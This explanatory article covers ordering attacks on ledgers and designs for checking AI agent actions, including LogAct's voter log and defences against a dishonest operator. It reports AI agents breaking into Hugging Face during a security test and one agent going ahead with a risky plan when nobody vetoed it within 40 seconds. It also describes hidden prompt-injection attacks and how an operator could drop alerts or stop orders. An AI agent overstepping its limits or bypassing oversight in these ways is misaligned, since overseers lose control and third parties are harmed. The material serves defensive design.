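Researchers in cooperative AI study how agents with different interests can work together. They often assume that agents can use commitment devices, which bind an agent to a course of action so that others can rely on it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists several kinds, including reputation, contracts, hardware and handing the decision to a trusted third party.

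*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever collects and orders the commitments can exploit them. On a ledger, agents' transactions are their commitments, and the party that orders them can simulate any number of responses before picking the most profitable one. Because only that party can simulate the others, it mostly gains at their expense, whereas other work had treated the ability to simulate another agent as an aid to cooperation.

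Auctions have the same weakness. Suppose two agents bid $900 and $700 for a delivery slot, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, $700. An auctioneer that reads the bids first can add a false bid of $899 and collect $199 more. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to attack one another's commitments. An agent might flood the network so that the mediator never receives a rival's offer, then propose a deal that leaves the others with almost nothing.

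The paper argues from examples and does not report an experiment with AI agents. It recommends building commitment devices on cryptography and public ledgers. Its authors consider monitoring participants and penalising cheaters less promising, because a penalty fails to deter when a single violation can earn far more than the penalty takes away. Two of the six authors work at Flashbots, a company that builds software for this market, and three work at the Ethereum Foundation, so they know the attacks well but also have an interest in the remedy they recommend.

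### The trading bots of April 2023

In April 2023, this problem affected bots that sandwiched other people's trades on Ethereum. The bots were conventional trading programs that did not use language models, but they relied on an intermediary's software to enforce the promised transaction order.

Such a bot looks for a large purchase in the public queue and submits a bundle of three transactions: its own purchase, the victim's purchase and its own sale. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) explains that the bundle is meant to run in this order or not at all. Companies called builders assemble bundles and other transactions into blocks. An intermediary called a relay keeps a block's contents secret until the proposer has signed a promise to publish it unchanged. About 90% of Ethereum's validators used this system, called MEV-Boost.

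Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, set up 16 validators. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026) and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describe what happened when one of them got its turn to propose a block:

1. The brothers posted eight purchases as bait, and the bots built sandwiches around them.
2. The brothers' validator signed the promise with two important fields set to zero, so Ethereum would not accept the signed block.
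3. The relay didn't check those fields and released the block's contents.
4. The brothers built a second block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the same tokens.
5. Ethereum accepted the second block. The bots had bought at inflated prices and were left with nearly worthless tokens.

The bots lost about $25 million within 12 seconds. The penalty for signing two blocks in the same turn was about 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), a tiny fraction of the gain.

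US prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud and money laundering in May 2024. A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. According to Protos' *Code is Law*, she found that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. Posting a transaction in the public queue is not a promise that it will end up in a block, and the false fields could not have influenced a relay that never checked them. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the brothers had acted morally or broken other laws.

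The firms therefore shouldn't rely on fraud law to secure a transaction order that nobody has promised them. They can ask a sequencer's owner for a contract. They can also write their conditions into the transaction, as the buyer's agent did with its minimum of 90 tokens. The ledger then enforces those conditions no matter who builds the block. CoinDesk reports that the bots the brothers targeted lacked certain checks.

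Language-model agents now trade on the same ledgers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes several accidents and the toolkits that give agents wallets. One agent meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. That was the agent's own mistake, but it shows how much money an agent can commit in a single irreversible transaction. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, Algithami (2026) advises agents to treat public transaction queues as hostile.

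### A dispute that reaches the ledger too late

An operator can cause a loss without trading. Suppose the smart contract lets the supplier's agent claim the $10,000 at noon on Friday, 24 hours after delivery, unless the buyer's agent has filed a dispute by then. Suppose also that the supplier has bribed the sequencer's owner.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 12:00 | The carrier delivers the pump parts |
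| Thursday 14:00 | The buyer's staff find water in the crates |
| Thursday 15:00 | A manager approves the dispute, and the buyer's agent sends it to the sequencer |
| Thursday 16:00 | The sequencer has ignored the dispute for an hour, so the agent files it through Ethereum instead |
| Friday 12:00 | The supplier's agent claims the money, and the contract pays |
| Friday 16:00 | The dispute finally enters the rollup |

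The agent's last resort was forced inclusion, a rule that lets a user get a transaction onto the rollup without the sequencer's consent after a set delay. The delay here was 24 hours, so the rule worked as designed but took effect four hours too late. The sequencer did not have to do anything, because the contract treated the absence of a dispute as consent, as with the five minutes of silence in the earlier example.

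### How long the dispute window has to be

The firms can calculate how long the window should have been. Let

- N be the longest time the buyer's side may need to notice a problem,
- R be the longest time it may need to react, which includes approving the dispute, trying the sequencer and filing through Ethereum,
- X be the longest time the operator can then keep the dispute off the ledger, and
- W be the length of the window.

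If the window opens at time 0, the dispute enters the ledger at N + R + X at the latest. The deadline is at W, so the buyer is safe only if

W > N + R + X.

If W is any shorter, an operator can push a dispute past the deadline by delaying it as long as it can. If X has no limit, no window is long enough. In the example, N and R were two hours each, so the 24-hour window was more than four hours too short.

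Arbitrum's *Forced transactions* gives X for Arbitrum One as 7,200 Ethereum blocks, or 24 hours. Optimism, another large rollup, publishes its software as the OP Stack, which other chains also use. According to Optimism's *Forced Transaction*, a transaction filed through Ethereum normally takes effect within 30 minutes but can take up to 12 hours if the sequencer is down. The 12-hour limit is a default that individual chains can change.

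| | Arbitrum One | OP Stack default |
|---|---|---|
| Longest exclusion (X) | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Notice and react (N + R) | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| The window must exceed | 28 hours | 16 hours |
| A 12-hour window | Too short | Too short |
| A 24-hour window | Too short | Long enough |
| A 48-hour window | Long enough | Long enough |

The firms should add a margin, because Ethereum can be congested too. They could also save an hour by filing through Ethereum straight away.

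On Arbitrum One, the delay can shrink to as little as 30 minutes after the sequencer has held messages back for a long time. The first withheld message normally still has to wait the full 24 hours, so the firms should use 24 hours in their calculations.

According to Optimism's documentation, if the sequencer stays down until the limit passes, the forced transaction gets a timestamp close to the time of filing. This could help the buyer, because a contract that compares the deadline with the ledger's own clock might accept a dispute that took effect hours after it was filed. But that would be little use if the firms' agents had already acted outside the ledger as if there were no dispute, for example by releasing the goods.

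If a dispute needs m moves by the buyer's side, each of which has to wait for an answer, the operator may be able to delay every move and add up to m × X in total. In Arbitrum's example, another chain depends on Arbitrum One to settle a challenge with 50 moves. Censorship that delayed each move by 24 hours would add 50 days, which is why Arbitrum introduced the shrinking delay. *Protecting L3 chains from L2 censorship*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, describes a different precaution, in which each side gets its own clock, as in chess, with enough time to make all its moves even under the worst possible censorship.

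A *Proposal* on Arbitrum's governance forum recommended cutting the delay to four hours, because every system on Arbitrum that relies on disputes has to allow for a day of possible censorship. But the delay gives an honest sequencer time to wait until Ethereum has finalised a message and then include it in an orderly way.

### What forced inclusion doesn't guarantee

Forced inclusion gets a transaction onto the ledger, but the ledger may still not execute it. According to Arbitrum, the fee may be too low by the time the transaction is processed, or the account may no longer have enough money. Each account also numbers its transactions, and the ledger drops a forced transaction if another one has used its number in the meantime.

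An untrusted sequencer could exploit this. Suppose it is holding back a small payment that the buyer's agent sent earlier under number 7. If the agent sees no trace of that payment and signs the dispute as number 7 too, the sequencer can process the payment during the 24-hour wait, and the ledger will then drop the dispute. The agent can avoid this by keeping enough money in a separate account that it uses only for disputes.

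On Arbitrum One, someone must also send a second transaction after the delay to move the message onto the rollup. Anyone can do this, but if the agent files the dispute and shuts down, the message may be left waiting. The user pays Ethereum's fees for both transactions. *Unstoppable Sequencing*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, concludes that forced inclusion is a useful way out but too expensive for running a rollup day to day.

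The rollup's owner can also weaken the forced inclusion rule by pausing the contract that accepts new messages or restricting it to approved accounts, though messages already waiting can still go through. If the same company controls both the sequencer and this contract, the rule offers much less protection.

Forced inclusion can undo transactions that agents believed were settled. If the sequencer has announced transactions but not yet posted them to Ethereum, the forced message goes ahead of them. Computers that followed the announcements must then discard those transactions, and the sequencer may not restore them all. An agent that releases goods after a soft confirmation could therefore lose the payment, so for large sums it should wait until Ethereum has finalised the batch.

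Filing a message through Ethereum also gives it a public arrival time. If the rollup's rules set a deadline for including the message, anyone can check whether the sequencer met it.

### Ordering transactions before anyone can read them

An operator can't front-run an order that it can't read. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AGNT2*, use this idea in a rollup designed for AI agents, published in April 2026. On AGNT2, one agent requests a service from another, and the ledger holds the payment until the response arrives. A request passes through four steps:

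1. The agent encrypts the request with the public key of a committee that is separate from the sequencer.
2. The sequencer puts the encrypted requests in order and publishes a commitment to that order.
3. The committee's members each release a share of the decryption. Any two-thirds of them can read the requests together.
4. The ledger processes the requests in the order already fixed.

The committee has n members, with n between 16 and 64, and t = ⌈2n/3⌉ of them are needed to decrypt, where the brackets mean rounding up. This protects against early reading, but it also means that just over a third of the members can stop decryption by withholding their shares:

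| Members | Needed to decrypt | Enough to block decryption |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | 6 |
| 64 | 43 | 22 |

A higher threshold would make it harder to read requests secretly but easier to block them. AGNT2 fines members that miss the deadline for their shares. Ruan and Zhang are inconsistent about how many colluding members can read the requests early. Their definition requires t, but elsewhere they write that secrecy already fails with t − 1.

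Encryption does little against censorship. If the buyer's agent is the only one with a reason to contact the escrow contract on Thursday afternoon, a sequencer that can tell who sent an encrypted message can leave it out without reading it. AGNT2 relies on forced inclusion for that case.

For price-sensitive requests, AGNT2 adds commit-reveal, which needs no committee to keep the request secret. The agent publishes a hash of its request and reveals the request itself some blocks later. The hashed text should include a long random number. Otherwise, if only a few requests are plausible, the operator can hash each one and see which matches. The operator can also delay the reveal past its deadline, so the reveal period has to satisfy the same inequality as the dispute window.

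### Making blocks include what others have seen

Inclusion lists limit a proposer's ability to leave transactions out. Before each block, several other validators publish lists of valid transactions they have seen. The network then rejects a block that omits a listed transaction, usually with an exception for blocks that are already full.

The buyer's dispute would need to reach only one honest validator that writes a list. This fallback could cut the longest exclusion from hours to a few blocks, as long as validators that write lists honestly are selected often enough. However, a typical list determines only whether a transaction is included, not where it goes in the block, so the proposer could include both the dispute and the supplier's claim and put the claim first. The proposer might also get around the list by filling the block with its own transactions, although this can be expensive.

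The method also depends on other validators that can reject a bad block. A rollup with a single sequencer has none, so its users need forced inclusion through the parent chain.

### When a majority can't decide the order

Fair-ordering protocols try to restrict position as well. Several servers record when each transaction reaches them, and the ledger follows the order that most of them saw. Unfortunately, a majority order doesn't always exist. Suppose three honest servers receive the buyer's dispute (D), the supplier's claim (C) and a freight invoice (F) in different orders because of network delays:

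| Server | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | D | C | F |
| New York | C | F | D |
| Singapore | F | D | C |

London and Singapore saw D before C. London and New York saw C before F. New York and Singapore saw F before D. A ledger that follows the majority on each pair would have to put D before C, C before F and F before D, which is impossible.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve this, because longer cycles can have larger majorities supporting each step. With four servers and four transactions, the same pattern produces a cycle in which three of the servers support each step. With n servers and n transactions, n − 1 servers can support each step.

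*Themis* (Kelkar et al., 2023) therefore provides a weaker guarantee. If enough servers received one transaction before another, the ledger must not put the first in a later batch than the second, but the two may share a batch. Transactions that form a cycle go into the same batch, and the guarantee doesn't cover their order within it.

An operator could try to create such a cycle on purpose. Without the freight invoice, two of the three servers above put the dispute before the claim, so the dispute would take priority. If the supplier's ally sends the invoice so that it arrives before the other two transactions in Singapore, between them in New York and after them in London, all three end up in one batch and the dispute loses its priority. The firms can protect themselves by writing the contract so that a dispute always takes priority over a claim in the same batch.

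The servers can also record only when a transaction reached them. An operator that carries the agents' messages can delay the dispute before any server sees it, and an honest majority of servers will then agree that the claim came first. Arbitrum describes fair ordering by a committee of servers as a long-term goal.

### One sequencer or a committee

Replacing the sequencer with a committee changes whom users have to trust. Capretto and colleagues designed a committee in which every member can accept transactions. The members propose sets of transactions and agree on a set drawn from all the proposals, so a single dishonest member can't keep out a transaction that the others propose. The parent chain accepts a batch only if f + 1 members have signed it, where f is again the maximum number of dishonest members, so at least one signature comes from an honest member.

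A single sequencer can keep the rollup running by itself, but it can also halt the rollup or ignore a user. The committee, as in PBFT, needs more than two-thirds of its members to be honest and working. With a committee of four, the firms would be safer from one bribed company but would depend on at least three organisations to make progress.

Under the liveness guarantee that Capretto and colleagues call termination, every valid transaction that reaches an honest member eventually appears in a batch. The proof assumes partial synchrony, so the guarantee doesn't set a time limit in hours. A firm that needs a value for X therefore still needs a forced-inclusion rule with a fixed limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover the order of transactions, so front-running remains possible.

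In its first phase, AGNT2 uses the simpler arrangement, a single sequencer that orders all requests. A rotating committee would take over only in the third phase. Ruan and Zhang describe the sequencer as trusted for liveness but not for correctness, because outsiders can recompute its results and have one hour to challenge a false one. The sequencer posts a bond, which it loses if it censors a request for too long. Judging by the brothers' 1-ether penalty, the bond would deter cheating only if it exceeded what the sequencer could gain.

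If the sequencer ignores a request, the agent can submit it through the parent chain, and AGNT2 is designed to include it within 30 seconds to 10 minutes. The limit is 10 minutes when traffic is low and 30 seconds when it is very high, so a new ledger with few users would have the slowest fallback. Even 10 minutes is far shorter than the 12 or 24 hours on today's large rollups.

The fallback matters because AGNT2 refunds the caller if no response arrives before the request expires. A sequencer could therefore wait until a translation agent has done its work, withhold the response until the request expires, and leave the agent unpaid. AGNT2 sets the expiry time to at least twice the interval between settlements on the parent chain, so a request lasts at least 20 minutes when traffic is low. An agent that finishes with less than 10 minutes left can't rely on the fallback.

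AGNT2's one-hour challenge window is long enough to contest false computations. Ruan and Zhang estimate that a monitoring program would need at most 12 minutes to fetch the data, find the error and file a proof on the parent chain. The window would be far too short for the firms' dispute over wet pump parts, in which people need four hours before anyone files anything. AGNT2 leaves disputes about service quality to future work.

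These figures come from a design, because nobody has yet built AGNT2's main processing layer. Each response must name its request, which keeps the sequencer from recording a response before its request but doesn't settle which of two competing requests goes first. Ruan and Zhang have also put off the formal proofs that their ordering rule works and that a censoring sequencer can't block progress. Firms that used the ledger before those proofs exist would be basing their deadlines on a 10-minute limit that nobody has tested against a hostile sequencer.

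## Recording and checking actions before they run

A challenge window lets the firms contest a result after a ledger has recorded it. There is no such window when an agent emails a customer, deletes files or pays through a bank, so any check has to come before the agent acts. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which an agent writes every intended action to a shared log and waits for approval there before the action runs.

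### Four roles and one log

LogAct divides an agent into programs with four roles, which coordinate through the log. If the escrow firm built its agent this way, a payment would go as follows:

1. The driver reads new messages and asks the language model what to do next. It writes the model's answer to the log, along with an intention such as "pay the supplier $10,000 for shipment 42".
2. One or more voters read the intention and vote for or against it. One voter might be ordinary code that compares the amount with the contract, and another a language model that looks for signs of manipulation.
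3. The decider applies the current voting policy and writes either a commit or an abort.
4. The executor carries out the intention only after it reads a commit. It then writes the result, which the driver uses to plan the next step. After an abort, the driver goes straight back to the model.

Every log entry has a type, and each program may write or read only certain types.

| Entry | Who writes it | Who reads it |
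|---|---|---|
| Mail | People and other agents | Driver |
| Model's answer | Driver | Driver, optionally voters |
| Intention | Driver | Voters |
| Vote | Voters | Decider, optionally other voters |
| Commit | Decider | Executor |
| Abort | Decider | Driver |
| Result | Executor | Driver |
| Policy | Administrators | All |

The permissions matter most for the executor, because it runs code that a language model wrote. That code might otherwise approve its own future actions, so the executor can't write votes or commits. It also runs separately from the voters and the decider, so it can't alter their programs. A manipulated executor could still write a false result, but an auditor could detect this by comparing the log with what happened.

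A voter's approval can go out of date before the action runs. The voter might see three votes for release, approve the payment, and miss a withdrawal that arrives a second later. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend that voters judge the logic of the action. Here the intention should be "pay if three votes for release still stand", and the executor should check that condition as part of the payment.

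### Shutting out an old driver

If a driver stops responding, a replacement can take over. But the old driver may only have lost its connection, and two active drivers could each send a payment in response to the same message. The replacement therefore starts by writing a policy entry that makes it the only valid driver.

Suppose driver B writes this entry just as driver A writes an intention. B's entry lands in slot 9 of the log and A's intention in slot 10. Every program that reads the log must ignore slot 10, because A lost its role at slot 9. A shuts itself down when it reads slot 9. If the entries had landed in the opposite order, A's intention would have been valid. The order of the log determines whether the intention is valid, so nobody has to find out whether A crashed or was merely slow.

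The decider doesn't need this protection. Two deciders that apply the same policy to the same votes reach the same decision, and the executor ignores the second commit.

### What the voters stopped

The team tested LogAct on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads while it does a legitimate task. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions. The attacks targeted an unnamed model from 2024.

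| Set-up | Successful attacks | Useful tasks completed without an attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model alone | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| With a rule-based voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| With a rule-based voter and a language-model voter | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model alone | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The remaining 1.4% of attacks involved only an exchange of text, so the voters had no proposed action to block. LogAct thus stopped every unwanted action, though using both voters reduced useful work by three percentage points.

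New attacks would probably get through more often, because the team wrote the rules with the help of a model that had examined the target's runs. The newer model did better without voters, although it was released after the benchmark and may have been trained on it.

The second voter recovered most of the lost work because it could overrule the first. The test's policy required only one approval, so an attacker had to fool only one voter. For a $10,000 payment, the escrow firm should require both approvals.

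Another experiment tested recovery. An agent had to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint, for each of about 2,000 folders. On the eighth run it exceeded a three-minute limit, and the team stopped it after 1,184 folders. A recovery agent read the log, worked out why the code was slow and rewrote it in about half a minute. The new code finished the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

This shows that a log can save an agent from starting again, but the case was easy because repeating a checksum does no harm, unlike repeating a payment. The recovery agent's policy also committed every intention without a vote, so the experiment didn't test whether voters can judge a recovery plan.

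### If the log's operator is dishonest

Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the log is durable and available, keeps entries in the right order and enforces write permissions. They build it on ordinary databases or replicated storage, which can tolerate crashes but not a dishonest owner. The attacks below come from analyzing what such an owner could do, and Balakrishnan's team didn't test them.

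**Withholding a vote.** If the policy requires two approvals and the operator hides one, the decider waits and the agent stalls. Aborting at a deadline ends the wait safely, but the supplier still doesn't get paid. Only a second route for votes would fix that. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) adds a signed heartbeat, a message sent at regular intervals, to hash-chained records, so that stopping the recorder leaves a provable gap. If voters sent such heartbeats through the log, the firm would notice an interruption sooner, though it couldn't tell whether a voter had stopped or the operator was hiding its messages.

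Another of LogAct's policies, in which the first vote decides, gives the operator more control. If two voters disagree, the operator can determine the outcome by choosing which vote to deliver first, so the policy is safe only with a single voter.

**Hiding a policy change.** Suppose one approval is enough until 9:10, when an administrator responds to a fraud warning by requiring two. The operator hides the new policy from the decider, which commits a payment at 9:15 on one genuine vote. *Mandato* (2026) addresses a similar problem that arises when an agent's permissions are withdrawn. Withdrawals are signed, and the enforcing program blocks actions when its information about withdrawals is too old. Similarly, if the decider required a signed confirmation of the current policy, issued within the last two minutes, it would refuse the 9:15 payment. The operator could still hide a change for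 up to two minutes, and it could stall the agent by withholding the confirmations.

**Inserting an approval.** The log's operator controls the software that enforces write permissions, so it can add a vote in a voter's name or write a commit without a vote. Voters can prevent this by signing their votes, provided the executor checks the signatures itself instead of trusting the commit.

According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. The voter should therefore sign a hash of the complete intention, not of a summary such as "pay the supplier", together with the intention's slot number and the policy version.

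An executor that holds the bank password could still bypass the log. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the credential for an outside service only to an adapter, a separate program that connects to that service. If the adapter checks the signed votes, neither a forged commit nor a manipulated executor can trigger a transfer.

An adapter of this kind also makes the log more complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and hash chains can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. It cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

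The operator could show the executor an old approval again. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) binds each approval to one action and one state of the data, and marks it as spent before the action starts, so a retry can't reuse it. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that a system may issue a fresh token for an approval it has already used. The single-use limit therefore has to apply to the underlying payment as well as to each token.

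The list of spent approvals must be stored where the operator cannot roll it back. Zheng and colleagues cite a report of single-use tokens that reappeared when a password-management system was restored from a backup.

The operator could revive an old driver, A, by showing the executor A's intention without B's entry in slot 9. The executor would detect the missing entry if it checked the witnesses' signatures on the log's hash before acting. Each new driver could also get a higher number than the last, and the bank could reject instructions from any driver whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. But A could still get a payment through before B first contacted the bank.

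### Whether to repeat an action after a crash

Suppose the executor sends the payment and crashes before it writes the result. The log then contains a commit without a result, exactly as if the crash had come before the payment. When the executor restarts, it can follow one of two rules:

- **At-least-once execution:** repeat the action until a result arrives. The supplier eventually gets paid, but perhaps twice.
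- **At-most-once execution:** never repeat the action automatically. The supplier doesn't get paid twice, but may not get paid at all.

LogAct aims for at-most-once execution, which favours safety, rather than at-least-once execution, which favours liveness. When an executor restarts, it writes a special result entry, and the driver prompts the model to investigate. The model may propose checking the bank account, repeating the payment or undoing something, but the voters must approve each proposal. The old executor may still be running, so the outside services have to block it or tolerate repeated requests.

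Checking the account before retrying a payment isn't always enough, because the first payment may still be on its way. Li, who proved this, also found that being able to check can make agents overconfident. When an action might already have taken effect, the strongest models duplicated it in 28% to 31% of runs if they could look it up, but in only 13% if they couldn't. In the latter case, they usually asked a human. Automatic retries by ordinary software beneath the agent also cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

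If the bank accepts idempotent requests, the executor can safely repeat the payment with the original key. Otherwise, at-most-once execution is better for large payments, with a person settling unclear cases.

### Undoing some steps and postponing others

An agent can reverse some actions with a compensating action, such as cancelling a freight booking. If a job fails halfway, the agent can undo the completed steps in reverse order. *Atomix* (2026) notes that this works only if every effect is reversible and has a correct procedure for undoing it. A refund from the supplier is a poor compensating action because the supplier may refuse.

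Atomix holds back irreversible effects until the whole transaction commits. *Cordon* (2026) also delays them until it can check the whole task, since steps that look harmless one by one may be harmful together. The escrow firm's agent should book freight and collect confirmations before it pays.

A compensating action, such as cancelling a booking, is also a message, so the channel's operator can delay it. If a carrier accepts free cancellations until noon, the operator can make the agent miss the deadline by holding its cancellation until 12:01. An agent that uses an untrusted channel should treat a booking as reversible only if the cancellation period is longer than the longest possible delay.

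### Nothing, or the approved transaction once

Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, gives a precise condition for agents that move money on public ledgers. Let τ be the transaction that the software displays for approval in a session σ, and let real(σ) be the collection of transactions that take effect as a result, with repeats counted separately. The condition is

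real(σ) = ∅ or real(σ) = {τ}.

Either nothing happens, or exactly the approved transaction happens once. The agent may have misunderstood the user and proposed the wrong transaction, so somebody still has to check it, but they only have to compare the amount and a few other details with the user's request.

A real loss prompted one of the rules behind this guarantee. On 30 April 2026, an agent in Yin's system was supposed to exchange 200 USDT, a token that tracks the dollar, for bitcoin. The software reported a failure, so the agent tried again. Both transactions went through, three minutes apart, and the agent spent 400 USDT.

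Yin proves that seven rules are enough to satisfy the condition. The proof rules out three kinds of violation:

1. **A different transaction.** The software doesn't produce the signing key until it has displayed τ and recorded an approval. An automated caller also needs permission for that type of transaction.
2. **An altered transaction.** Just before signing, the software checks the balance on the ledger. If the balance is too low, it refuses instead of sending a smaller amount.
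3. **A second copy.** The software reports an unclear outcome as uncertain, not as failed. An agent may retry only after confirming that the first transaction is absent from the ledger, and the server answers a repeated request with the earlier response.

The proof assumes that the code is correct, the keys are safe, the ledger never rewrites its history, and the node (the computer that answers the agent's questions about the ledger) is honest. An untrusted operator running the node could hide the first payment and trigger a second. Even with an honest node, the third step seems to allow a second payment, because the first transaction may still be in transit when the agent checks. On ledgers that number each account's transactions, the agent can prevent this by reusing the original number for the retry.

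Yin names three further limits. The server recognises repeated requests for only 30 seconds, so an operator could hold a copy of a request for 31 seconds and then deliver it as new. A job that needs several transactions may stop partway. When no human is present, the software checks whether the agent may make transfers but not whether the amount makes sense, so an agent told to send one token could send ten.

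The code can also fail to follow the rules. In an early version, some programs sent "false" as text, which the software read as "true", so it treated unapproved transactions as approved.

Yin tested the rules on 60 prompts designed to cause mistakes. The share handled correctly rose from 10.2% to 81.7% with Claude and from 10.0% to 86.7% with a MiniMax model, but only from 56.7% to 60.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which often declined to act even without the rules. Results for a fourth model, GPT-5 nano, were incomplete. The comparison runs recorded only whether a model requested a transaction and did not execute it, so they don't measure how much money the rules would save.

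### Paying for the damage

If an action has caused harm that nobody can fully undo, the remaining option is compensation. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, present Recourse, in which the company running an agent deposits a bond before the agent acts. A smart contract fixes what the agent may touch, how to repair the damage, which losses count, what evidence is needed and how much the bond pays. Recourse sorts actions into three classes:

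| Class | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A database update with a reliable undo log | Undo it |
| Compensable | Deleting too many records when a backup exists | Restore what is possible, then pay for the rest up to a cap |
| Excluded | A data leak or an irreversible transfer | Require strict approval beforehand |

The $10,000 payment is an irreversible transfer, so Recourse wouldn't cover it. It would suit an agent that damaged the firms' shipping records.

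In simulations of database failures, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8% on average, compared with permission checks and local repair. One test suggests that payouts account for less than half of the reduction. Uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470 in that test, with 1,332 units of the reduction coming from running fewer harmful actions and 1,198 from payouts. An ordinary escrow company with the same payout rules achieved the same reduction. The ledger's advantage is that no single company can refuse to pay or block a challenge.

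That advantage depends on somebody checking the claims. When the evidence is clear enough, Recourse accepts a claim unless someone disputes it within a set period. Suppose the claimant deposits b, a challenger must deposit γb, and checking the claim costs c. The winner takes the loser's deposit, so a challenge is worthwhile only if the probability p that the claim is false satisfies

p > (γ + c/b) / (1 + γ).

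With deposits of $1,000 each and a $100 checking cost, p must exceed 55%. In the simulation, the uncompensated loss was about five times as high when nobody challenged inflated claims. An operator could have the same effect by delaying a challenge until the challenge period ends, so the period has to allow for the longest possible delay, as with the dispute window for the pump parts.

The company that runs the agent may also withhold the evidence. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that makes this costly. The company deposits money to back promises that software can check, such as "the agent emails only addresses on this list". After each recorded action, the user receives a signed count of the records so far and a hash of them. If the user reports a broken promise, the company has three days to send records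 that match the hash to an independent verifier. If it doesn't, the user wins automatically.

In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with false alarms in 6.7%. Many of the missed violations depended on permissions that users had given in ordinary conversation, which the software couldn't check. When the team changed the agents' software to record such details in a fixed format, detection rose to 79.8%.

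Under the three-day rule, a company is presumed to be at fault if its records don't reach the verifier within three days. That is fair if the company controls its own connection to the verifier. But if an untrusted operator carries the records, it could withhold them for three days and make an honest company liable, so the company needs a second route to the verifier.

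## Keeping oversight working when messages are withheld

The people who supervise agents depend on messages too. Suppose a manager at the escrow firm oversees its agent through the shared log. A monitoring program sends her an alert when a payment looks odd, she approves large payments, and she can order the agent to stop. The log's operator can interfere with all of this without forging anything:

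| Message | What happens if the operator drops it |
|---|---|
| Alert to the manager | She sees a quiet log and assumes that all is well |
| Approval or refusal to the agent | The agent waits or, if it takes silence as consent, pays |
| Stop order to the agent | The agent carries on |

Because signatures can't reveal a missing alert, the monitoring program should also send heartbeats, which are signed, numbered reports sent every few seconds even when there is nothing unusual to report. A missing heartbeat shows that messages may not be getting through.

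Even if an alert arrives, it doesn't stop anything by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Acting or halting when no reply comes

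When no reply arrives, a fail-open system proceeds as if it had approval, which puts safety at risk, as in the earlier payment examples. A fail-closed system halts, which puts liveness at risk because the operator can block a correct payment by dropping the manager's approval.

Agents may choose the fail-open rule without being told to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, during the OpenAI test, one agent announced a risky plan to the others, gave them about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time.

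Web browsers have a longer history with this choice. A website's certificate is a signed file that links its name to its public key. If someone steals the matching secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. To check for this, a browser must query the issuer's server, which returns a signed statement of whether the certificate is still good.

Adam Langley, who worked on the Chrome browser, explains in his ImperialViolet post *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) why browsers of the time accepted a certificate when a revocation check got no answer. Ordinary networks lost some answers, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocked the checks until guests logged in. If browsers had rejected certificates in these cases, an attacker could also have taken many websites offline by flooding one issuer's servers.

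A thief who wants to use a stolen key has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can usually block the browser's revocation check too. In ImperialViolet (2012), Langley compared checks that can be blocked this way to a "seat-belt that snaps when you crash". A thief who can't block the check can send the browser a genuine statement, issued before the revocation, that the key is good. Such statements typically stay valid for days.

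In CA/Browser Forum's *Certificate lifetimes* (2017), a mailing-list discussion, one participant defended certificate checks, arguing that even if 10% got no timely answer, the other 90% would still protect users. That is true if the losses are accidental, but an attacker who controls the connection will block the answer to the check on the stolen certificate.

Langley did see a use for fail-open checks on programs that arrive by email, because someone who can send an email often can't block the recipient's checks. Similarly, a fail-open fraud check could protect the escrow firm from a dishonest supplier, as long as the supplier hasn't bribed the operator.

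One proposal for websites is to use certificates that expire within days. An attacker who blocks news of a revocation then gains only a few days, because the browser won't accept the certificate after that. The same idea works for agents, with permissions that last seconds.

### Permission that runs out

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed this idea for computers that kept local copies of files from a shared server. Under a lease, the server could not change a file for a short term, such as 10 seconds, without approval from every computer that held a copy. Until the term ended, a computer could use its copy without checking with the server. If the server had to change the file but couldn't reach one of the computers, it waited for the term to end before making the change. Both sides could detect the end of the term without exchanging another message.

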